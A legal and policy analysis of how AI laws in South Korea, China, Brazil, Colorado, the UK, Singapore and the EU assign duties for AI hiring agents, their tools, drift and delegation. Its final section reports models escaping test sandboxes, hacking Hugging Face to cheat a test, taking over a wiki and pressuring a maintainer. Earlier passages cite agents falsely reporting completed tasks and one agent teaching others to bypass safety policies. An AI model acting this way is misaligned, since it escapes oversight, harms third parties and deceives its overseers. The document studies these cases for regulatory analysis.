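South Korea's AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact AI", which CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines as an AI system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. One listed area is judgments that significantly affect a person's rights, such as employment and loan assessments. Whether the stricter rules cover B's agent therefore depends on how it is used.

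The law assigns duties to "AI business operators", of which there are two kinds. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others. A use operator provides products or services using AI supplied by a development operator. However, the articles on high-impact AI apply to operators in general and do not specify which kind must do what. Article 34, for example, requires an operator to plan how it will manage risks, explain results and protect users, to arrange human oversight, and to keep records. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that the two kinds of operator do not correspond to the EU's provider and deployer.

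Under the guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, B is both a development operator and a use operator. A firm that only resold B's agent would be a use operator. C is neither, although "use operator" sounds like a description of it, because the ministry classes it as a "user", someone who receives an AI product or service. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) works through a very similar hiring example.

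Operators owe most of their duties to users, so B has to protect C, and nobody has a clear duty to protect the applicants. Under Article 31, for example, B must tell C that its product runs on high-impact AI, though C presumably knew that when it bought the product. The main exception is an assessment of the system's effects on people's fundamental rights, but Article 35 only requires operators to make an effort to carry one out.

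Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the ministry has protected the wrong party. "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect," he writes. An employer can negotiate terms with its supplier, but an applicant has no contract with B and may not know the agent exists. He is right about C, though a small business that buys an agent on standard terms has less bargaining power than his argument assumes.

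The ministry wanted to avoid burdening every industry that uses AI, so it excused employers and hospitals, but it then had to give their duties to someone else. The guidelines therefore expect developers to monitor systems in real time and collect feedback after customers start using them. B might manage this if it runs the agent on its own servers, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download could not.

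A court could still reject the ministry's reading, because the guidelines are not binding. Park argues that the words "by use of" fit a business that deploys AI better than one that builds it. This is more convincing for a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI, and so provides a service by using it, than for a retailer that uses B's agent to choose its own staff. The retailer provides no AI service to anyone, so C might remain outside the definition even if Park is right about hospitals.

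The guidelines also limit high-impact uses in recruitment to fully automated hiring. If C requires a recruiter to approve each rejection, the agent may fall outside the high-impact rules. Whether B has any high-impact duties could therefore depend on a setting that C controls. This limit also gives both companies a reason to require a recruiter's approval, even if the recruiter rarely reads the applicant's file.

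A's position is unclear because the guidelines do not state whether a general-purpose model can itself count as high-impact AI. They also do not explain who takes over the developer's role when a customer changes a system's purpose, whereas Article 25 of the EU Act does. D probably has no duties unless its degree-checking service uses AI.

Some of this may change, because the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has told the ministry to seek amendments that would protect "affected persons" instead of users and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Park belongs to the council and led the drafting of a prototype for these proposals, so the council's support is not independent confirmation of his views. In November 2026 the council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to the ZDNet Korea report *AI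 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Ten days later, the same outlet's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covered a lawyer's complaint that companies still could not tell who had which duties. The lawyer also said that Korea lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

### China: services offered to the public

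China has no general AI statute. Park lists separate measures that took effect between March 2022 and September 2025, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. A company's revenue and the size of its model do not affect whether the Measures apply.

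The service provider bears the duties. Under Article 9 it is responsible for generated content as the producer of that content, and under Article 7 it must use lawfully sourced training data and models. Under Article 22, providers include companies that offer their service through a programming interface, the usual way for one firm's software to call another firm's model. A company can therefore be a provider even if the public only sees products that other companies have built on its model.

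It is unclear whether the exemption covers B. B sells the hiring agent to employers, which suggests that B does not serve the public, but the agent also writes to candidates, who are members of the public. C fits the exemption more easily because it uses the agent for its own recruitment. Article 4 requires steps to prevent discrimination in training data, algorithm design and the service itself, but this helps a rejected candidate only if the Measures apply. Otherwise the candidate would have to rely on another law, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires automated decisions about people to be fair.

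China's approach makes sense for a chatbot with millions of users, because the authorities can hold one identifiable company responsible for what the chatbot produces. It suits a hiring agent less well, because the harm comes from decisions the public never sees.

### Brazil: a role for each company

Brazil's bill 2338 is closer to the EU model. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and it was under review in the Chamber of Deputies when Park's article appeared in 2026.

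In the bill, "artificial intelligence agents" are people and organisations, specifically developers, distributors and deployers, so the term covers B but not B's software. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit, which clearly describes C.

The Senate's text lists screening and evaluating job applicants among its high-risk uses, and gives developers and deployers separate duties for such systems. It also gives people rights against decisions by high-risk systems, including the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to ask for human review. A would have further duties as a developer of general-purpose AI. The bill therefore avoids Korea's confusion over whom the law protects, but gives ordinary employers more duties.

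### Colorado: from high-risk systems to influential outputs

Colorado's legislators have written two AI laws, and the changes between them show how much the duties depend on definitions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the 2024 act, SB 24-205, the first in the United States to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision", such as whether to hire someone, or was a substantial factor in making one. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact.

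That law never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between supporters of stronger consumer protection and businesses worried about the cost. Businesses could also hope for federal help because, as Lowenstein Sandler notes, the Trump administration had issued an executive order challenging state AI laws. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, after a lawsuit over the act. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

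Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses "automated decision-making technology" as its basic term instead of "AI system". The term covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology need not be autonomous or learn from data, so a fixed scoring formula could qualify. This is close to Schuett's suggestion that legislators describe the risky technology directly instead of trying to define AI.

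The law's trigger is narrower, because the technology is "covered" only if people use it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. B's agent meets this test when it ranks candidates, but probably not when it books interviews or sends out decisions, because the law excludes routine scheduling and the communication of decisions. The law also excludes advertising, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about Texas's HB 1709 and job advertisements on social media does not apply to it.

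Developers and deployers no longer have a special duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, although the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to them. Their new duties are mainly to give people information and a way to challenge a result.

C has the most duties. It must notify candidates that it uses the technology. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also explain within that time how to request more information, including the sources of the personal data. The candidate can ask C to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have authority to overrule the agent, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the agent's output.

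Suppose again that D returned the wrong degree record. A candidate could use these rights to find out where the information came from, correct it and ask for human review. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are meant to make such errors less likely, whereas Colorado's help the victim discover and fix them. But the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the agent ranks an older applicant low using accurate data, the applicant has nothing to correct. Their one option is to ask for human review, which C must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

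B, as the developer, must give C the information C needs to meet these duties, including the agent's intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review. B must also tell C about material updates. For example, if A releases a new version of its model and B knows that switching to it will probably change the rankings, B must tell C.

The new definition of a developer extends further along the value chain than the EU's definition of a provider. It includes a company that makes a component for use in covered technology, unless another company built the component in without the maker's actual knowledge. A could be a developer if it contracts with B to supply a model for hiring, and so could D if it sells its degree checks for use in hiring agents. The law excludes databases from automated decision-making technology, but a database might still be a component of such technology.

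D's duties would then be less certain. A developer owes the documentation duty to deployers of covered technology "developed by the developer", and D could argue that it developed only a component. The attorney general can make rules to clarify the law, and it would help if they addressed this.

Colorado's law differs from the EU Act in two other ways. If C builds a hiring agent only for its own use, C is just a deployer in Colorado but would also be a provider under the EU Act. Colorado has a specific exclusion for general chatbots. A's office assistant falls entirely outside the Colorado law if it answers questions for consumers, nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions, and A's usage policy forbids using it for them.

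A's ban would probably not protect C if C used the assistant to rank applicants anyway. The exclusion applies only if no "person" intends the technology for such decisions, and C counts as a person. In a discrimination case, a court would divide fault between the companies according to their conduct, and A would not be liable under this law for a use it had neither intended nor promoted.

Colorado's second law is easier for businesses to follow, and rejected candidates learn more under it than under Korea's law. But it drops the first law's requirement that companies look for discrimination before anyone complains. That was a substantial concession, because few applicants can see a pattern that only appears across thousands of decisions.

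### The United Kingdom and Singapore: duties that firms already have

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so businesses have to look to existing law, including data protection, consumer and financial law. In a 2023 policy paper that Park quotes, the government committed to regulating AI based on its likely outcomes in particular applications, without assigning risk levels to whole technologies.

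DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this approach to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition and consumer protection (CMA), financial services (FCA), personal data (ICO) and communications (Ofcom). In the paper, published on 31 March, all four agree that existing law applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The paper is meant to encourage debate and is not a statement of policy.

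The regulators are less clear about which organisation they mean. The accountancy body ICAEW paraphrases the paper as holding the deploying organisation responsible, which would be C. The regulators' own phrase is broader, and elsewhere they also expect providers of agentic AI to uphold consumer rights. Existing law supports the broader reading, because each company is responsible for its own part.

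Most of the duties relating to the hiring agent come from data protection law. C will usually have the main ones because it decides why and how to use candidates' data, while B often handles the data on C's behalf. D must keep its degree records accurate even if it has no role under an AI law. EU data protection law also imposes this duty on D. The Equality Act 2010 covers unfair discrimination in recruitment, but none of the four regulators is responsible for enforcing it.

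Relying on existing law avoids many disputes about definitions. It also means several authorities may be involved at once. The DRCF paper gives the example of a retail assistant that could raise concerns for all four regulators. Some of them have issued more specific advice, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points to the CMA's guidance of 9 March for businesses that deploy agents.

Working out what happened is a harder problem. The regulators accept that errors can spread from one agent to another and that limited transparency in such systems makes it harder to establish who is responsible. They suggest mapping the systems involved and setting clear thresholds for human approval. These precautions are sensible, but no general AI law requires B to test its agent for accuracy before selling it. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses have asked regulators not to draw a sharp line between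 agentic and other tools, and would prefer duties that depend on what a system does and how autonomous it is.

Singapore also lacks a general AI statute, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess risks and limit an agent's access to tools and data before using it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and give its users enough information and training. Organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

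C could follow this advice by requiring a recruiter to check any missing degree before the agent can send a rejection. This would address D's error more directly than most of the statutes do, but C is free to ignore the advice.

The table shows how each approach would apply to the hiring agent.

| Law or guidance | Trigger | B, the builder | C, the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Use in hiring, which the guidelines limit to full automation | Operator with the main duties | Protected user, on the ministry's reading |
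| China, generative AI measures | Offering generated content to the public | Provider, if its service counts as public | Probably exempt |
| Brazil, bill 2338 (not yet law when Park wrote) | High-risk use, including recruitment | Developer | Deployer with separate duties |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Output that materially influences a hiring decision | Developer, which must inform C | Deployer, which must inform candidates and offer correction and review |
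| United Kingdom, existing law | Conduct that existing law covers, such as using personal data | Duties for its own part | Usually the main data protection duties |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | None, because it is voluntary | Advice only | Advice only |

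## Which agents and tools fall between the legal roles?

Colorado's law may cover D as the maker of a component, but the EU AI Act gives D no role of its own. The Act is still a good test of whether companies behind AI agents can escape regulation, because it defines its roles in detail and has rules for both models and systems. Suppose B launches the hiring agent in January 2028, so that the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply from the first day. Each variation below changes only one fact in this arrangement.

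### The first day

As before, A is the provider of the model, B is the provider of a high-risk system, C is the deployer, and D only needs a written agreement with B.

B would also become a model provider if it retrained A's model heavily enough. According to Nannini and colleagues, non-binding guidelines from the European Commission set the threshold at more than one third of the computing used for the original training. Adapting a model for hiring would normally take far less computing.

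Each company can do most of what the Act requires of it. A can describe its model. B can test the agent together with D's service, because B chose the service and has a contract for it. Nannini and colleagues point out that B's duty to look for risks goes beyond what A discloses, so if A's documentation doesn't mention how the model treats career breaks, B has to find out for itself. C's recruiters have instructions written for the tools the agent uses.

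If D returns a wrong degree record on the first day, the authorities can ask B why its agent relied on the record without checking it. D's lack of a legal role matters little as long as B knows about D and can check its work.

### C gives the agent a new tool

A month later, C connects the agent to a service that searches candidates' social media posts. The agent now reads material that B may never have tested it on. Responsibility depends on what B planned.

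If B's original assessment covered this service, B is still the provider and C is still an ordinary deployer. If B's instructions restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, C has broken its duty to follow them. C has probably also made a substantial modification, which would make it the provider under Article 25. B would then have to give C documentation and technical access, but C is a retailer, and its recruiters probably don't know how to prove that a modified AI system is accurate and secure.

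The outcome is less clear if B sells the agent with a feature for connecting any outside tool. B can argue that it foresaw new tools, so C has not modified the agent. But then B is still the provider and is responsible for how the agent behaves with tools B has never seen.

B cannot solve this by testing every path in advance. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths through a task of *n* steps, so four tools and six steps allow up to 4,096 paths, and a fifth tool raises the number to 15,625. Most of these paths would make no sense in recruitment, and the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a test of every path. But B cannot test any path through a tool it doesn't know about.

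B could instead limit which tools customers can connect. Nannini and colleagues argue that such limits have to be built into the software through which the agent reaches its tools, because the model may not follow a written instruction. An agent with permission only to read a calendar cannot delete appointments, even if it reads a CV with hidden instructions to do so. In the same way, B could block every tool it has not approved. Some customers would prefer a more flexible product, but B could meet its duties.

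The supplier of the social media service is harder to bring under the Act. It should have a written agreement with B, the provider of the high-risk system, but B may not know that C uses the service. The agent might also choose a service itself from an online registry in the middle of a task. Nannini and colleagues observe that the rule on written agreements assumes the companies already have a relationship, which is impossible in this case. Without a contract, a recital in the Act only encourages the supplier to cooperate.

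### C uses a general office agent for hiring

Suppose instead that C never buys B's product and uses A's general office agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, whether A or C is the provider depends on whether A promoted this use or ruled it out. Either way, one of them has the provider's duties, but C would struggle to fulfil them, since A owes C no information about a use that A has forbidden.

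Nannini and colleagues advise companies in A's position either to exclude high-risk uses through technical restrictions as well as contract terms, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee.

An agent can also start doing high-risk work without anyone choosing that use. Suppose a manager at C tells the office agent to clear an inbox that happens to contain forty job applications. The agent ranks them, replies to the best ten applicants and archives the rest. C could argue that it never changed the agent's purpose. A regulator could reply that C was using the agent under its own authority and let it act on everything in the inbox. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by giving vague instructions. But the Act does not address this case directly.

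In other cases it is unclear whether a use is high-risk at all. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, so the share may be lower now. Among other examples involving agents, Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a vocational training institution.

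*Mind the Gap* goes further and argues that the Act's division between provider and deployer "collapses" when companies build agents from parts. Its example is a deployer that takes an openly available model, adds software that lets the model act repeatedly towards a goal, and connects it to a live database.

This overstates the problem. If C did this to screen applicants, it would be both provider and deployer, as it would be for any system it built in-house. The real difficulty is that C might not know enough about the model, because open-source developers are largely exempt from the duty to inform companies that build on their models.

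### The agent's behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can change after release even if nobody installs a new version. Engineers call this drift. Nannini and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent adapts, which have different legal consequences.

An agent that chooses among documented tools, or uses what it learned earlier in the same session, is working as planned, provided B tested and documented this behaviour. If the agent retrains its model on recruiters' decisions, and B's assessment did not allow for this, the retraining may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

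Unplanned drift is the hardest case. Suppose the agent keeps notes from one vacancy to the next about which candidates the recruiters choose to interview. After several months it has begun to favour graduates of two universities, although the model and the software are exactly as B delivered them.

The Act does not treat a change to the agent as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it. B may have set limits on the agent's memory without being able to predict what the agent would do within them. Nannini and colleagues find that the Commission has not settled whether B "foresaw" this kind of drift in the agent's behaviour.

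The Commission's general guide to EU product rules doesn't help much with drift. Under the guide, a software change creates a new product if it alters the product's function or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. This works for an update that a company installs on a particular day, but drift has no such date. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that in June the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, was developing guidelines on substantial modification.

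B remains the duty-bearer in most versions of this case, because it has to monitor the agent after selling it. To do so, it needs records of what the agent remembers and does at C's offices. Nannini and colleagues recommend:

- saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules;
- comparing its behaviour with the results of the original assessment;
- setting thresholds beyond which B must reassess it;
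- writing down how B will decide whether a change is substantial.

B could start doing all of this now, but it is much less clear whether these measures would catch the change in the agent's preferences. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so B has to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation. B also cannot simply rely on the agent's own reports. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments in which agents reported completing a task when they had not. They also find that researchers have not yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together.

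An April 2026 paper concludes that a provider that cannot trace how a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts cannot lawfully put the agent on the EU market, because the provider cannot show that it still meets the requirements for accuracy, logging and human oversight. Legislators have since postponed those requirements, so for hiring agents the conclusion will apply from December 2027.

This is narrower than a ban on high-risk agents. For example, B could erase the agent's memory after each vacancy, which would remove the cause of the drift in this case. It is also reasonable to expect a company to show, before selling a product, that it stays within tested limits.

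However, B carries out its own conformity assessment of its hiring agent. It might honestly declare that the agent complies, based on tests that reveal little about how the agent will behave six months later. The legal obstacle that Nannini and colleagues identify would therefore not automatically keep such agents off the market.

B's agent may also suddenly rank candidates differently if A updates its model, even though neither B nor C has changed the agent. B is still responsible for the agent, so its agreement with A should require advance notice of updates and time to test the new version.

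### The agent hires another firm's agent

Now suppose B's agent delegates interviews to another company's agent, which it finds in an online marketplace. That agent questions candidates by chat and scores them, and B's agent uses the scores to decide whom to reject.

If the other company sells its agent for recruitment, it is also the provider of a high-risk system. Each agent then has a provider, but the two agents may still not work properly together. For example, the interviewing agent might give every suitable candidate at least 7 out of 10, while B's agent rejects anyone below 8. Suitable candidates who score below 8 would then be rejected, even though both agents work as their makers intended.

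*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that when an agent combines several companies' systems through tools chosen by the deployer, the Act makes no one the provider of the whole chain and requires no one to assess the combination.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat connected agents as a whole when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. A commentator quoted in Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, considers the treatment of such modular systems one of the guidelines' more practically relevant clarifications.

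On that reading, B is probably the provider of the combination, because it sells an agent that can pass on part of its hiring work. If C had connected the agents itself, C might be the provider instead. Nannini and colleagues add that companies must first decide how many systems there are. An agent that coordinates three specialised agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether those three are internal components or separate products.

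Even if B were responsible for the combination, it still could not assess an agent that its own product might choose next year. After the sale, B must monitor how its agent interacts with other AI systems, but Nannini and colleagues find nothing in the Act that compels the maker of an agent or tool chosen by B's product to cooperate.

Existing risk assessment methods don't fill the gap. Organisations following the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 should identify everyone an AI system might affect, but the standard has no method for doing this through a chain of agents. B's assessment may omit the people affected by the interviewing agent. Nannini and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies, so B might have to examine the messages between agents as well as the agents themselves.

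B could avoid much of this difficulty by letting its agent delegate only to agents B has already tested. That would again restrict what customers can do, and it would return B to something like the first day, with known suppliers and written agreements.

### Coverage and fit

Gardhouse and colleagues blame these problems on the Act's artifact-centred approach, which also assumes that regulators can assign each risk to a fixed set of companies. The tool that searches social media shows why this approach may fail. It makes the hiring agent riskier, but the Act does not classify the agent more strictly, because its intended purpose is still recruitment and its training compute is unchanged.

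The European Commission, by contrast, considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. But it calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

Nannini and colleagues also defend the decision not to define agents separately. Legislators regulated AI systems according to what the systems do, to avoid rewriting the definition for every new design. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one built the same way to summarise meetings triggers only transparency duties. This is a fair reply to the objection that the Act's rules depend only on technical features.

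The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents and write that the problems "do not primarily concern regulatory scope, but regulatory fit". Nannini and colleagues find some of the same problems when they try to turn the rules into practical steps. The two groups differ mainly over whether better standards and engineering can make the current approach work.

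The Act considers how people will use a system, but it relies heavily on what the provider wrote before selling it. Better engineering can help where B can restrict tools, memory and delegation, but it helps much less when a product's main attraction is that the customer can connect it to anything.

### The problem of many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties contribute to an outcome but none has enough knowledge or control to manage the whole risk. Reed and colleagues identified the same difficulty when they noted that some faults arise only from how the parts interact, so each company could do its own work carefully and still miss them.

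The Act addresses this mainly by having information passed along the value chain. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the information may arrive too late or be too general, and that C also needs technical means to monitor and override the agent. A warning in the manual about wrong degree records does not help much if C's recruiters cannot see which record the agent relied on.

Some evidence suggests that companies disclose too little. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. These figures cover only public disclosure, and developers may share more with their customers privately.

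Nannini and colleagues quote a legal scholar's term, "liability sponge", for a human overseer who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. A recruiter at C who must approve each rejection but can see only a score would be in this position.

Tool suppliers are perhaps the hardest case for Gardhouse and colleagues, because they have no role under the Act even though their tools are central to what an agent can do. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers and the companies that use their tools, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these would secure enough cooperation. For risks that involve several agents, they suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that companies already have to report, since no single company can see the whole pattern.

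### A score for each layer

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that regimes outside the EU also have few rules for the parts of a system that make it an agent. Darapaneni and colleagues divided AI systems into eight layers and scored how well six regimes cover each layer. The regimes are the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's administrative rules on AI, a combination of US federal and state law, and two voluntary standards, the NIST risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

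A regime scored 0 for a layer if none of its provisions applied to that layer, and 1 if it covered the layer only indirectly or through voluntary guidance. It scored 2 for a general duty and 3 for a specific, enforceable duty aimed at that layer.

| Layer | Group | EU AI Act | Average of the six regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Classical | 3 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval of information | Classical | 1 | 1.2 |
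| Model | Classical | 3 | 2.3 |
| Output | Classical | 2 | 1.7 |
| Memory | Agentic | 1 | 1.0 |
| Agent, including delegation | Agentic | 0 | 0.3 |
| Action | Agentic | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback | Agentic | 2 | 1.7 |

The four classical layers have an average score of 1.9, compared with 1.0 for the four agentic layers. Four of the six regimes score zero for the agent layer. Darapaneni and colleagues found no instrument that defines delegation between agents or an agent's authority to act, and none that requires authorisation for each action.

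The survey presents the scores as its own reading of the law, "not a measurement", and gives the basis for each score so that readers can change it. Some scores look doubtful. The NIST framework receives 1 for the agent layer because it mentions agents, but China receives 0 although its AI safety framework mentions them too. The EU's 0 is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the EU's general rules for AI systems cover agents, because a general duty should score 2 on the survey's scale.

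Raising China's score to 1 and the EU's to 2 would lift the agentic average only to 1.1, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on these choices. It doesn't depend on the grouping either. Feedback, which includes monitoring after sale, matters for every AI system, not just agents, and leaving it out of the agentic group would lower the average to 0.7.

The averages still need to be read with care because they treat the step from no rule to voluntary guidance as equal to the step from a general duty to a specific one, and they give voluntary standards the same weight as binding law. The survey also gives higher scores to rules written for a particular layer, but B's general duty to make its agent accurate may protect candidates better than a specific rule on delegation that nobody enforces.

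### Three kinds of gap

Critics often use the word "gap" for different problems. Sometimes the Act makes nobody responsible, sometimes it gives responsibility to a company that lacks the information or control it needs, and sometimes it imposes a duty that nobody yet knows how to meet. An actor-centred rule, whether based on size, role or conduct, would help with some of these problems more than others.

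| Gap | Clearest example | Would an actor-centred rule close it? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty-bearer | The supplier of a tool that the agent finds for itself | Yes, if the rule covers tool suppliers by role |
| A duty-bearer without the needed information or control | C, after it uses A's office agent for hiring against A's terms | Only if the rule also makes A share information or access |
| A duty no one knows how to meet | B, when it must detect unpredictable drift across several agents | No, though the rule could require something more achievable |

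A rule based on size would do little to fix cases where no one has a legal duty. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover A, which already has duties, and exclude a small company that checks degrees. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that California's and New York's frontier AI laws may miss risks from capable agents that smaller companies build or use.

A rule based on role could cover D. Legislators might require any company that offers a service for AI agents to correct known errors and warn its users about them. They would have to word the rule carefully, because an agent can use almost any website as a tool, and a small business that only publishes its opening hours online should not have to take on this compliance work. Limiting the duty to companies that sell tools for high-risk uses would protect such businesses, but would also leave out general services that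 an agent finds for itself.

Always holding C responsible would make it easier to find someone to fine, but C would still be unable to examine A's office agent. A better rule would require A to provide information whenever it knows that a customer is using its agent for hiring, even if its terms forbid that use. A could then either help C or cut off C's access.

According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible even when an agent acts autonomously. If C's agent chooses an unknown tool and sends it candidates' details, C is therefore responsible for that use of the data. Assigning duties by role makes clear who must answer to the authority, but C may still not know what the tool did with the details.

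Changing who bears the duty would not produce a reliable test for unpredictable drift. A rule about B's conduct could instead require things B already knows how to do, such as saving snapshots, limiting the agent's memory and stopping it when results look wrong. Another practical test, from the Spanish authority's guidance, is that an agent should not combine processing untrusted material, access to sensitive data and autonomous action affecting people without human oversight.

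B's agent could easily do all three, because it reads CVs from strangers, handles candidates' personal data and can reject people. C could comply by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The recruiter might catch a wrong degree record, but would probably not notice that the agent had begun to favour two universities unless someone also compared its decisions across many vacancies.

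## Do the rules reach a company whose agent breaks out during testing?

In the hiring examples so far, B had already launched its agent when something went wrong. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems during tests, and at least one of those models had never been on sale. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for developers depend on a company placing a model or system on the market, or putting a system into service. A developer whose model escapes during a test can therefore argue that it had no duties yet.

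### What happened in the tests

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), the company was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks inside an isolated environment, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models left that environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to the other, an unreleased research model.

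Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Meta had confirmed its own case in August, according to CNN.

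In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that the model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer, though no harm resulted. The organisation running the test had not built the model.

Two more OpenAI cases became public later. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Its agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

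### Two exemptions for research

Suppose company A is testing a new model in California, and the model escapes and enters the servers of a hospital supplier in Lyon. The *EU AI Act* (2024) has two exemptions that A might use.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A is unlikely to benefit from this exclusion. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) stresses the word "sole" and points to a recital that treats scientific research separately from research aimed at products. He explains the difference by analogy with EU chemicals law, where scientific research is done under controlled conditions at laboratory scale, while product research aims to develop a substance or improve its production. By that comparison,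 training a deliberately flawed model to study how deception arises is scientific research, but finding ways to use training chips more efficiently is product research.

Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, because some pure science is enormous, such as work at CERN's particle collider. But a company that plans to sell its model has a commercial purpose too, whatever the scale. A would also struggle to call a test controlled after the model had left it.

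Article 2(8) is much more useful to A. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks this exclusion covers the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his interview with Euronews: "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity."

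The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That describes B trying out its hiring agent on real candidates. A's model did reach a real company, but A meant its test to stay inside a simulation, and nobody intended the model to attack a hospital supplier. The UK institute's test was closer to real-world conditions because the internet connection was on, but its purpose was not to check compliance with EU law.

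The definition of real-world testing favours A, although a regulator could reasonably reply that the exemption excludes such testing because it exposes outsiders to harm, and that an accidental escape does the same. Even without the exemption, the Act would cover A as a provider only if A had placed the model on the market or put a system into service.

### When the model is already on sale

The regulator's task is easiest if A is testing a model that EU customers can already use. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it does not apply to a later test. If the model is among the most advanced, Article 55 would require A to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks.

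This matters for the Hugging Face breach because GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available. OpenAI could argue that the version in the test, with its refusals reduced, was a different model from the one its customers used. That argument's strength depends on what OpenAI changed. Sun and colleagues propose a boundary under which removing an outside filter changes the system but not the model, whereas retraining changes the model's parameters. OpenAI could also point out that the unreleased model did most of the damage.

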